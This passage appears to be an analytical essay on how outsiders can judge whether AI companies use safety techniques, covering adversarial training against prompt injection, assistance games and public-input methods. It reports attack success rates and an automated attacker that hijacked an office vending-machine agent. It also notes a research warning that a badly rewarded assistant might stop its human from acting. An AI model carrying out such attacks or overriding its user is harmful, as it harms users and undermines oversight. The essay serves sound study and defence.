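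A comparison with and without the technique is better evidence, because the company must have had both versions to test them. This comparison is easy to make when the technique works outside the model's weights. For example, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, with the site's safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. To test a training technique this way, the company has to train two models that differ only in that technique, which costs more. The company should also say which of the two it released.

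Released code, data or weights are the strongest evidence, because outsiders can use them to redo part of the work. The files from Huang and colleagues let anyone recalculate which principles passed the cutoff, but not retrain the model. Laidlaw and colleagues released their code and models, so another laboratory can test their finding that the assistant cut a simulated player's building actions from about 200 to 158. Weights alone let outsiders test a model's behaviour, but contain no readable record of its training.

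Fully open models allow the most thorough check. Their developers publish the weights, training data and code, and often checkpoints from during training. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does this with its OLMo models. An outsider can search the data for the examples the developer says it used, then repeat the post-training from a saved checkpoint, once with the technique and once without. Post-training usually takes far less computing power than pretraining, so a university may be able to afford this even if it couldn't train the whole model.

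Repeating a training run will rarely produce identical weights, because small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic grow during training, so an outsider has to compare how the models behave. A close match makes the developer's account much more credible, though the published data could still differ from the data the developer used. The companies with the most capable models do not publish enough for an outsider to try this.

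Job advertisements, staffing and computing power can support a claim but seldom settle it. An advertisement for a specialist in adversarial training shows that a company wants to do such work, and a large team shows that it has the staff to do it. A list of who did what is more useful because it can link the research directly to a product. The paper by Shi and colleagues, for example, credits one of the project's leaders with designing how the work fitted into Gemini's post-training.

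Computing power is informative only if the technique needs a lot of it. The same researchers spent less than $10 to create a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a small computing budget wouldn't rule out adversarial training. It would be stronger evidence against a company's claim that it searched for new attacks throughout the training of a large model.

### How far the evidence should move a reader

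Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim:

$$P(U\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid U)\,P(U)}{P(E\mid U)\,P(U)+P(E\mid \text{not }U)\,(1-P(U))}$$

U means that the company used the technique in the product, and E is the evidence. P(U) is the probability that U is true before seeing the evidence, and P(U | E) is the probability afterwards. The numbers in the following examples are illustrative.

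Suppose there is a 30% chance that the technique shipped, and that a company would mention it in a blog post 80% of the time if it had shipped and 50% of the time if it hadn't. Out of 1,000 such cases, the technique shipped in 300, and 240 of those have a blog post. It did not ship in the other 700, and 350 of those also have a post. So 240 of the 590 posts are about techniques that shipped, which means a post raises the probability from 30% to about 41%.

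Suppose the reader instead finds a system card that compares results with and without the technique, and that such a card has a probability of 0.5 if the technique shipped and 0.05 if it didn't. The 1,000 cases then include 150 cards for techniques that shipped and 35 for techniques that didn't, so the probability that the technique shipped rises from 30% to about 81%. The card is less common than the blog post even when the technique shipped, but it is better evidence because it is ten times as likely when the technique shipped as when it didn't, while the blog post is only 1.6 times as likely.

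The result depends heavily on the guess of 0.05, which may be too low because companies sometimes test a technique on an experimental version and then release something else. With a figure of 0.2, the same card would bring the probability to only about 52%. The lower figure is easier to defend if the company states explicitly in the card that it released the version with the technique.

The starting probability should also vary by technique. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes adversarial training as "almost ubiquitously used" on the most advanced models, while interpretability and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) are rarely used in products. A reader might therefore start at 90% for adversarial training, and the blog post would raise this only to about 94%. For a technique that starts at 5%, the system card with a comparison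 would raise the probability to about 34%, so the technique probably still didn't ship. The starting figure also has to fit the claim in the template. Adversarial training in the loose sense may be nearly universal, but that is weak evidence of how many companies search for new attacks throughout training.

### When silence counts

A missing document is also evidence against the claim that a technique shipped, if the company would probably have published the document had the claim been true. With the figures used above, the absence of a with-and-without comparison would lower the probability from 30% to about 18%. But suppose companies publish such comparisons much less often, with probability 0.1 if the technique shipped and 0.01 if it didn't. A comparison would still raise the probability to 81%, because the ratio is still ten to one, but its absence would lower the probability only to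 28%.

For many techniques, companies probably seldom publish evidence that they use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, which found that few disclosed their full methods. Companies may want to hide defences such as adversarial training from attackers, but they have less reason to hide interpretability research, which Delaney and colleagues consider relatively unproblematic to publish. Silence about adversarial training should therefore count as weaker evidence that a company doesn't use it than silence about interpretability. A company may also publish nothing simply to avoid the work of writing a paper. When Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a company a zero in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they mean that they found no sufficient public document, so the company may still be doing the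 work.

An omission is stronger evidence when the company has usually reported the missing information. If three system cards in a row compared each model with and without a certain safeguard, and the next card leaves out the comparison, readers have good reason to ask whether the company dropped the safeguard or disliked the result.

### Sources that copy one another

CyberScoop, ITPro and eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* all repeated the statement in OpenAI's post on Atlas that the company had adversarially trained the new model. These articles leave the probability in the illustrative example at 41%, because the journalists were relying on OpenAI's statement and would have written much the same articles if it had been false. Applying the ratio of 1.6 four times, once for the post and once for each article, would wrongly raise the probability from 30% to about 74%.

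An article deserves separate weight only for what its writer learned elsewhere, for example by interviewing an engineer or seeing training records. ITPro reported that security researchers had found serious flaws in the Atlas browser within days of its release. That is independent evidence about how secure Atlas was at launch, but not about how OpenAI trained the model it released in December.

Two documents from the same company can also depend on each other. If the blog post and the system card in the example were independent, they would raise the probability from 30% to about 87%. But the writer of the post may have taken the claim from a draft of the card, or both writers may have relied on the same mistaken engineer. If the post only repeats the card, the probability stays at 81%.

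## Three techniques followed from statement to product

By late 2026, several AI companies had described adversarial training of their released models in some detail. The public record contains much less about assistance games, which university researchers have gotten to work in a version of Minecraft, and about social choice aggregation, which had a small influence on one generation of Anthropic's Claude models.

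### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) set out the theory in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Laidlaw and colleagues write the quantity that the human and the assistant both try to maximise as:

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}R\left(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta\right)\right]$$

Here π_H and π_R are the human's and the assistant's ways of choosing actions, s_t is the state of the environment at step t, and a^H_t and a^R_t are their actions at that step. R is the shared reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. θ now stands for the goal, rather than a model's weights as in the formula for adversarial training. The human's choices can depend on θ, but the assistant can use only what it has seen so far.

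Because the assistant has to learn the goal by watching, the human has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the human's best choice isn't always to do the task exactly as they would alone. For example, a gardener with ten minutes would water the nearest bed thoroughly if working alone, but with a robot watching, it is better to splash a little water on every bed that needs it, because the robot can then finish them all.

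For years, researchers tried this only on very small problems with around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. With many more goals, planning under uncertainty takes a very large amount of computation, and the assistant also needs a realistic model of how people behave.

The Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built is much bigger. The two players share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types (counting air). The assistant has more than 20,000 possible actions. A correct change to the building earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. If the assistant assigns probability q to a block being correct, placing it has an expected immediate reward of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so at 30% confidence the expected loss is 0.4 points.

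A beginner is nearly always below 50%. When the researchers used PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, the assistant mostly learned that building loses points, and it built 0.0% of the house. Several adjustments raised this to 7.2%. One of them rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, and the researchers warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. The assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting so that it could do the work itself. A company could therefore stop solving an assistance game by making one change to the reward, without changing how it describes its method.

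AssistanceZero, the researchers' own method, separates predicting the goal from acting on that prediction. A neural network takes in the history of the game and predicts which block belongs in each cell, what the human will do next, how well the game is going and which actions look promising. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves, then chooses a move. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions better match the search's choices and what happened in the game. The design extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go.

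This training takes far more games than real people could play, so the researchers needed a simulated human. Simulations that were optimized only for the reward built houses much faster than people do, while those that only imitated people were too slow. The best one combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. This simulated human needed 245 actions on average when building alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26% of the house. The researchers also trained an assistant to imitate an expert human helper, much as companies begin post-training by having a model imitate good answers. That assistant built about 3% of the house and saved the simulated human only four actions.

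Real players also found AssistanceZero more helpful than the imitation-trained assistant, rating them 3.1 and 1.7 on a five-point scale. They rated a human expert 4.0. Each player built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, once alone and once with each of the three helpers. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with full training on human feedback, because they thought raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as whether stepping left was more useful than going up.

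All eight researchers were at the University of California, Berkeley. They leave language models to future work but propose a method that treats each chat message as an action. The hidden goal is a task from a large collection. One language model plays a user who knows the task, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

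An outsider can use this recipe to know what to look for in a company's account of its training. Hidden tests alone are not enough, because if the prompt states the whole task, the assistant has nothing to infer about the person, and the company is doing ordinary reinforcement learning with tests the assistant can't see.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning and worked examples of the company's Model Spec in its sections on general training and on teaching the model its values. Neither section mentions assistance games, nor does Anthropic's November 2025 account of training Claude to work safely in a browser. OpenAI trained Astra to pause for the user's approval before making certain purchases or sending certain messages. The company attributes this behaviour to a written confirmation policy that the agent receives with its instructions,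 although an assistance game might teach the same thing.

The published evidence therefore puts assistance games at level 2, studied in research, and that research was done at a university. I checked only two documents from two companies, a very small sample that can't rule out production use somewhere in the industry through late 2026. A paper applying the chat recipe to a product model would raise the verdict to level 3. Level 4 would require a system card stating that a released model was trained with users whose goals were hidden from it, and that its score depended on those goals.

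### Adversarial training at Google

Google's product team gave an unusually full account of hardening Gemini 2.5 against prompt injection. Shi and colleagues report that attacks adapting to the model succeeded about half as often as they had against Gemini 2.0.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) calls Gemini 2.5 the company's "most secure model family to date". This compares Gemini 2.5 only with Google's earlier models, so it can be true even though adaptive attacks often succeeded.

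Google's later statements are harder to connect to a model. In a post about defences for Gemini in its Workspace office software, Google lists adversarial training, red-teaming and threat analysis among its longstanding security practices. Google doesn't specify a version of Gemini in the list or explain how much each practice contributes. In a follow-up, Google writes that it is "continuously improving" resistance to these attacks, which could mean more adversarial training, better filters or both.

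Gemini 2.5 is at level 4, though the version Shi and colleagues named was a preview. Google has good reason to keep using the training, since it did not cause the loss of general ability that the team had expected, but applying the rating to newer Gemini models means inferring that Google did so. A Gemini system card that named the technique and the attacks for the model it covers would remove most of the doubt.

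### Adversarial training at Anthropic

Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain planted instructions. According to its November 2025 account, reinforcement learning rewards the model for recognising these instructions and refusing to follow them, even when they look authoritative or urgent. The company also published attack success rates for four models in its Chrome browser extension. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and could adapt its approach.

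| Model | Model alone | With original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The first column is the relevant one for a claim about training, because the safeguards work outside the weights. Without safeguards, Opus 4.5 did better than the other three models, beating Sonnet 4.5 by 5.8 percentage points. But those two models differ in many ways, and Anthropic says only that it trains "Claude" this way, not how much of the training each of the four models received. The improved safeguards made a bigger difference. They lowered the rate for Sonnet 4, the oldest model in the table, from 13.8% to 2.0%, well below the rate for Opus 4.5 without safeguards.

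A later post, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, describes a more systematic procedure. The company keeps a library of attacks from its automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train future models. This meets the standard for adversarial training, since the model learns from attacks that worked against an earlier version. Anthropic doesn't use that term in the post, so a reader who searched for it would miss this example.

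Another test used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Without added safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. The best safeguards of November 2025, which had looked so effective in the table, only reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 to 16.7%, which shows why it matters what each test contains when comparing results. With newer probes, which scan web content for attacks, and a classifier that checks each action, no attack succeeded against Opus 5.

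Anthropic counts only attacks that "reached the model", which excludes cases where the model never opens the page containing the attack. If testers plant 1,000 attacks and a model sees 500 of them and obeys 50, its rate is 10% by Anthropic's method and 5% if all the planted attacks are counted. Anthropic's method makes sense for testing whether training taught the model to resist attacks, because a model that misses an attack by chance hasn't resisted it.

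Newer Claude models are harder to attack in outside tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. These results are evidence that the models resist attacks, but they add little evidence that Anthropic used a particular method.

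Anthropic's own description of the library supports level 4 for the Claude models that followed Opus 4.5 in the browser product. The procedure may well be a standing practice, but before assigning level 5, a reader would want each new system card to confirm that the model was trained on the library. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists prompt injection among the things Anthropic evaluated, but a company can evaluate resistance to it without having trained for it.

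### Adversarial training at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the strongest evidence of continued use. *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes an internal model built only to attack other models. OpenAI trained it against a varied group of defender models, rewarding GPT-Red for causing real failures, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new kinds of attack. OpenAI then used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6.

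OpenAI's use of GPT-Red is closer to the strict mathematical form of adversarial training than Google's fixed collection of attacks is, because GPT-Red performs the inner search for inputs that make a model fail. It may still fall short, because OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it on GPT-5.6 and does not state whether GPT-Red searched for new attacks as GPT-5.6's weights changed.

GPT-Red is a capable attacker. OpenAI copied the scenarios of an earlier public contest and compared GPT-Red's attacks with those of human red-teamers, using GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also took control of a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and got it to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

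OpenAI reports that one family of attacks discovered by an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model itself instead of hiding text in a web page. This second figure is less informative because, although the test used new environments, GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability to use attacks hidden in images. A model trained against GPT-Red could therefore remain vulnerable to both kinds of attack and still score almost perfectly on this test.

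In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model continues the GPT-Red approach, using "adversarial training with an automated red-teaming agent". On OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means failures fell by a factor of about 18.

The outside test shows a smaller gain. On 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of about three. Part of the difference in the rates comes from the counting. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

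$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 attempts about 14% of the time, so a failure rate well below 1% and a success rate of 8.5% can both describe the same model. But this difference in counting is unlikely to explain all of the gap between 18 and three, and the choice of attacks probably matters too. OpenAI's internal test came from the same GPT-Red programme as the training, while Gray Swan collected its attacks elsewhere. OpenAI also describes the Astra version Gray Swan tested as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", which makes it harder to tell how much of the gain came from training.

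OpenAI handled this problem better in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing. Half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra across these tests. But it compares only successive models, and Astra's training also changed in other ways, including the pretraining data and the grading of its answers, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

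OpenAI's use of the technique is much less doubtful. OpenAI writes that it had used GPT-Red or its precursors in training every production model since GPT-5.3, and the Astra card extends this to September 2026. That supports level 5 for OpenAI's main models as of that date, though it relies on the company's word. It also partly answers the question left open by Atlas's retirement, because the practice evidently continued after the browser was retired. The phrase "each successive production model" may not include every smaller or specialised version. The verdict would return to level 4 if OpenAI released even one model without this training, or if a later model's card dropped the technique without explanation.

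### The case for social choice

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers who train on feedback already make collective decisions, because they choose whom to ask, what kind of answer to collect, how to combine the answers and what to do with the result. Economists and political scientists who study social choice have spent decades working out the properties of different rules for such decisions, and developers who ignore this work may adopt a bad rule without noticing.

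One property they discuss is independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of an option should not change which kind of option wins. Language models produce near-copies all the time. Suppose five people compare a full answer to a medical question with an answer that carries a warning, and the full answer wins by three votes to two. Then a second version of the answer with a warning is added. Everyone ranks it just below the first version, and their other preferences stay the same. Under the Borda count, which averages each option's share of the votes against its rivals, the full answer still scores 0.6. The original answer with a warning gets 40% against the full answer and 100% against its own copy, so it wins with an average of 0.7.

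The theory can't determine which rule a company should use, since no rule has every attractive property, or who should have a vote. But when a company names its rule, critics can find faults like this one, which they couldn't do if the company said only that it had "listened to the public".

### Anthropic's public constitution

Collective Constitutional AI, the 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues, used a formal rule under which a principle passed if the product of two opinion groups' support was at least 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule, because a large group could not simply outvote a small one. Neither group's support can exceed 100%, so every principle that passed needed at least 72.3% in both groups. A minority spread evenly across both groups had less protection. If 86% of each group supported a principle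 and 14% objected, it would score 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and pass.

The rule was used only to select statements. *C3AI* (2025) notes that the researchers then grouped and rewrote them by hand before fine-tuning the model, and that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it. So even in the research model, it was uncertain how closely the chatbot followed the principles the public had voted for. In their list of contributions, Huang and colleagues credit one researcher with training the models and another with leading the training and evaluation, but they record no work on a commercial release, so the list doesn't connect the experiment to a product.

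Anthropic's model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), states that Anthropic added a principle to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights, and that the principle came from its research on Collective Constitutional AI. This is a clear claim about a released product, but it covers only one of the many principles that the public had approved.

The principle had passed a real vote, since a formal social choice rule helped produce the public constitution. But Anthropic's staff then chose this principle and left others out, and the company has not described a rule for that choice. If Anthropic had let the vote decide, it would have adopted the whole list or explained its exceptions. The company also credited the added principle with reducing stereotyping in the model. Because scores on bias tests such as BBQ partly depend on reasoning ability, supporting that claim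 would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained with the principle.

Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles with the 2026 constitution by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, a long prose document that describes Anthropic's own intentions for Claude. Finding the idea of respect for people with disabilities in it would not show that the idea came from the public, since Anthropic's staff could have included it for their own reasons.

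The method as a whole is at level 2, because Anthropic published evidence of applying the full public constitution only to research models. One product of the method reached level 4 in Claude 3. Anthropic could raise the overall verdict by publishing a list of public principles that a current Claude model trained on and the rule that selected them, or by repeating the vote and committing in advance to adopt whatever passed.

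### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI began with pilot studies. It reported that around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in them. In August 2025 it published a survey of people in 19 countries. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each ranked answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best response. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. It had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, then looked for differences between the two rankings.

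The participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure estimates how well the Spec, as one model interpreted it, matched people's preferences, not how ChatGPT behaved. OpenAI warns that another model might interpret the Spec differently.

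One version of the process was automated and came close to a formal rule. A reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec, tested each one by ranking the answers again, and kept those that increased agreement with the participants. An outsider could in principle repeat this because OpenAI released the participants' data, but the result would depend on which model did the ranking. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals by hand. The researcher noticed things that the automated version missed, such as that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

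OpenAI's reviewers, however, made the final decisions, and they followed no stated rule. OpenAI says it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all others. The company did not show participants the final proposals, which left them no chance to object if it had misread their views. The adopted changes included guidelines on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

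For these changes to affect a product, OpenAI had to put them in the Spec and then train a model on it. A reader can compare versions of the Spec from before and after August 2025 to see whether the promised wording appeared and survived. In a general account of how it maintains the Spec, OpenAI says it is investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment. This suggests the programme continued, but the account doesn't identify any sentence in the current Spec that came from the public. The GPT-6 Astra card supports the training step, since OpenAI writes there that it teaches the model the Spec through a large and varied set of examples.

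OpenAI has consulted the public and may well have trained on some of the results, but it has neither claimed nor shown that it used social choice aggregation. If someone else made that claim about OpenAI, the published evidence would support level 2 at most, for the automated experiment. Researchers could test the claim by applying several voting rules to the participants' rankings in the released data and checking whether any rule reproduces the changes that OpenAI adopted. A match would suggest that the votes, rather than the reviewers, decided the changes, but it would show this only if OpenAI had fixed the rule beforehand.

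The table gives the verdicts on the evidence described above.

| Technique | Strongest evidence | Level of use | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | Minecraft study at Berkeley, including tests with real players | 2 | Companies may use them without publishing it |
| Adversarial training, Google | Product team's paper on Gemini 2.5 | 4 | Whether later Gemini models received it |
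| Adversarial training, Anthropic | Description of a growing attack library used to train Claude | 4 | Which models trained on it, and how much it helped |
| Adversarial training, OpenAI | Statement covering production models since GPT-5.3, and the GPT-6 Astra card | 5, as of September 2026 | Smaller versions and later releases; no test with and without it |
| Social choice, Anthropic | Published votes and rule; one principle adopted in Claude 3 | 2 for the method, 4 for the one principle | Whether anything from the vote remains in current models |
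| Social choice, OpenAI | Survey of about 1,000 people, with released data | 2 at most | Reviewers made the final choices by no stated rule |

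## Studies that score companies on what they disclose

Tracing one technique through one company's documents takes a lot of reading. Several research groups cover more companies by asking the same short questions about each one and publishing the scores. Most of the points depend on what each company has chosen to publish, so the scores don't directly rank how safe the companies are.

### From eight commitments to 480 scores

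In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect model weights from theft, label AI-generated images and sound, and study the risks of AI to society. The government did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises. Wang and colleagues tried to find out from the companies' publications.

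The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and wrote criteria for passing each one. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. With 16 companies, this made 480 scores.

They accepted only what companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand, then used an AI search engine to find documents they had missed. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at one flagship model per company, such as o1 for OpenAI.

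Two of the researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people guessing would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If both scorers awarded a point 53% of the time, the average in the final results, then p_e = 0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50 and κ ≈ 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

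The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with four points (13%). All 16 companies published enough about what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations that met the criteria, and only five reported the results of adversarial testing.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Members received two of the 30 points for belonging to the group, because the researchers accepted membership as evidence that a company shares information about risks. Those two points account for at most seven percentage points of the gap.

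### What earns a point

To pass on "advance AI safety research", a company had to produce research, or build research tools, for safeguards and safety evaluations. Twelve of the 16 companies passed. Apple passed because it publishes safety papers, and the researchers cited one on making language models produce less toxic text. Cohere's evidence included grants to outside researchers, and Scale AI's was a benchmark on weapons knowledge. OpenAI passed because of its Preparedness Framework, which is a company policy, although the company had also published research that would have qualified. Adobe failed because the researchers did not count its work on fairness as safety research.

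A company could pass this indicator without using any of its research in a product. The indicator requires level 2 at most on the five-level scale. A company that had built a dozen safety techniques into every model it sold would get the same single point as Apple.

The indicators on watermarking (hiding a detectable signal in AI-generated content) come closer to testing use. Amazon passed for images because it says that every image and video from its Nova models carries a watermark, which is a claim about a released product. Meta passed for audio because it had introduced AudioSeal, a method of watermarking AI-generated speech. The researchers' justification doesn't mention a Meta product that uses AudioSeal, so it supports only level 2. Each company received one point.

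The scoring was stricter elsewhere. Apple got no credit for saying it intended to label AI-generated images, and Meta got none for saying it intended to detect insider threats. But the researchers sometimes scored similar evidence differently. One indicator asks whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. Google passed with a general description of access controls on its production services, while Anthropic and Cohere failed because their access policies did not mention weights specifically. Wang and colleagues published a justification for every score, so readers can find such cases.

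Companies also earned points for promises that didn't apply to them. Eight companies received full marks for watermarking because their flagship models produce no images or sound. Palantir received full marks for protecting model weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. At least 36 of the 256 points awarded came from defaults like these. Excluding those items would lower the average from 53% to about 50%.

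Palantir's default points also seem to explain why the study gives two averages for model-weight security, the commitment with the lowest scores. The 17% in the abstract matches the average if Palantir gets none of the three points, and the 22.9% in the results matches the average if it gets all three.

### What a zero means

A zero in this study means the researchers found too little public evidence, and several companies with zeros had evidently done some of the work. Salesforce said it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but it failed the relevant indicator because it did not say whether they covered the required risks. Amazon, Google and Meta described adversarial testing but failed the indicator on reporting it because they left out the results.

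OpenAI's zero for detecting insider threats is harder to interpret. The entry cites a 2024 article with the headline "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The headline suggests the company was at least recruiting for such work, but under the study's rules, only OpenAI's own publications could count toward the score.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and that too much detail about security could help a thief. They still consider it fair to judge companies by their publications, because the commitments were public and the companies say they support transparency. They add that at least one company met each indicator on model-weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. This is a good argument for disclosing that an insider-threat programme exists,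 but a weaker one for disclosing the details an outsider would need to judge whether it works.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no scores. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains that suited their expertise. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains:

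$$S=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{r,d}\right)$$

S is a company's overall score, n_d is the number of reviewers who graded domain d, and g is the grade reviewer r gave the company in that domain, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

Anthropic had the highest score, 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while Mistral came last with 0.33. The letter grades can exaggerate small differences because the institute appears to round down. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B−, and OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard but a C+ for the same score in a passage of the results.

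Safety techniques have little influence on this total. Technical safety research is one of four indicators in the Existential Safety domain. If reviewers weighted the four equally, raising a company from an F to an A on research would add about 0.17 (4 ÷ 24) to its overall score. The information-sharing domain counts as much as Existential Safety, and one of its ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

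Reviewers do not have to weight indicators equally, however. Suppose two reviewers agree on the facts about a company and both give it an F for strategy, a B for monitoring, an A for research and a C for supporting outside researchers. If one weights the indicators equally, the company's overall score is 2.25, a C. If the other puts 70% of the weight on strategy and 10% on each of the others, the score is 0.9, a D−. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how often this happens. It defends flexible weighting as a way of letting experts emphasise what they consider most important, but concedes that it makes grading less consistent.

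The institute's grading sheets contain the evidence the reviewers saw, so they are more useful than the grades for checking whether a company uses a technique it names. The table summarises two of the four indicators on Existential Safety.

| Company | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 | Monitoring of AI used inside the company | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Promises to log all critical AI development and have AI review the logs | D+ |
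| OpenAI | 28 | Says a monitoring system already covers its standard internal coding agents | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | Will add safeguards if a risk assessment finds them necessary | D |
| Meta | 9 | Promises to assess risks from internal use and report to authorities where appropriate | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | No public plan found | F |
| Z.ai | 0 | No public plan found, but describes logging and live monitoring in its survey reply | F |
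| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0 each | No public plan found | F |

The publication counts extend a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch. The list includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm and leaves out research on capabilities. It counts major and minor results equally and doesn't record whether they were used in a product. Z.ai has no publications on the list, yet the institute credits it with "some proactive safety research built into products".

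Any such count also depends on how its compilers define safety research. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues mapped 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The institute's list has 56 papers from the same companies for 2023 and 2024. Both the periods and the definitions overlap only partly. Delaney and colleagues' largest category was making better use of human feedback, and another researcher could reasonably classify some of that work as capabilities research. They aimed to show which topics companies study, and for that purpose it matters less whether the findings reached a product.

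The monitoring indicator comes closer to measuring use, because the institute excluded research that did not say whether the company had adopted it or planned to. OpenAI describes a system, already running, in which a powerful model reads the full record of each internal coding agent's work, including its reasoning, and alerts the company to actions that may go against the user's intent or break company rules. If the description is accurate, OpenAI is using the technique internally, though not in a product for customers. Anthropic describes a goal, and Google DeepMind describes a condition. Anthropic and OpenAI still received the same grade because reviewers graded the domain as a whole.

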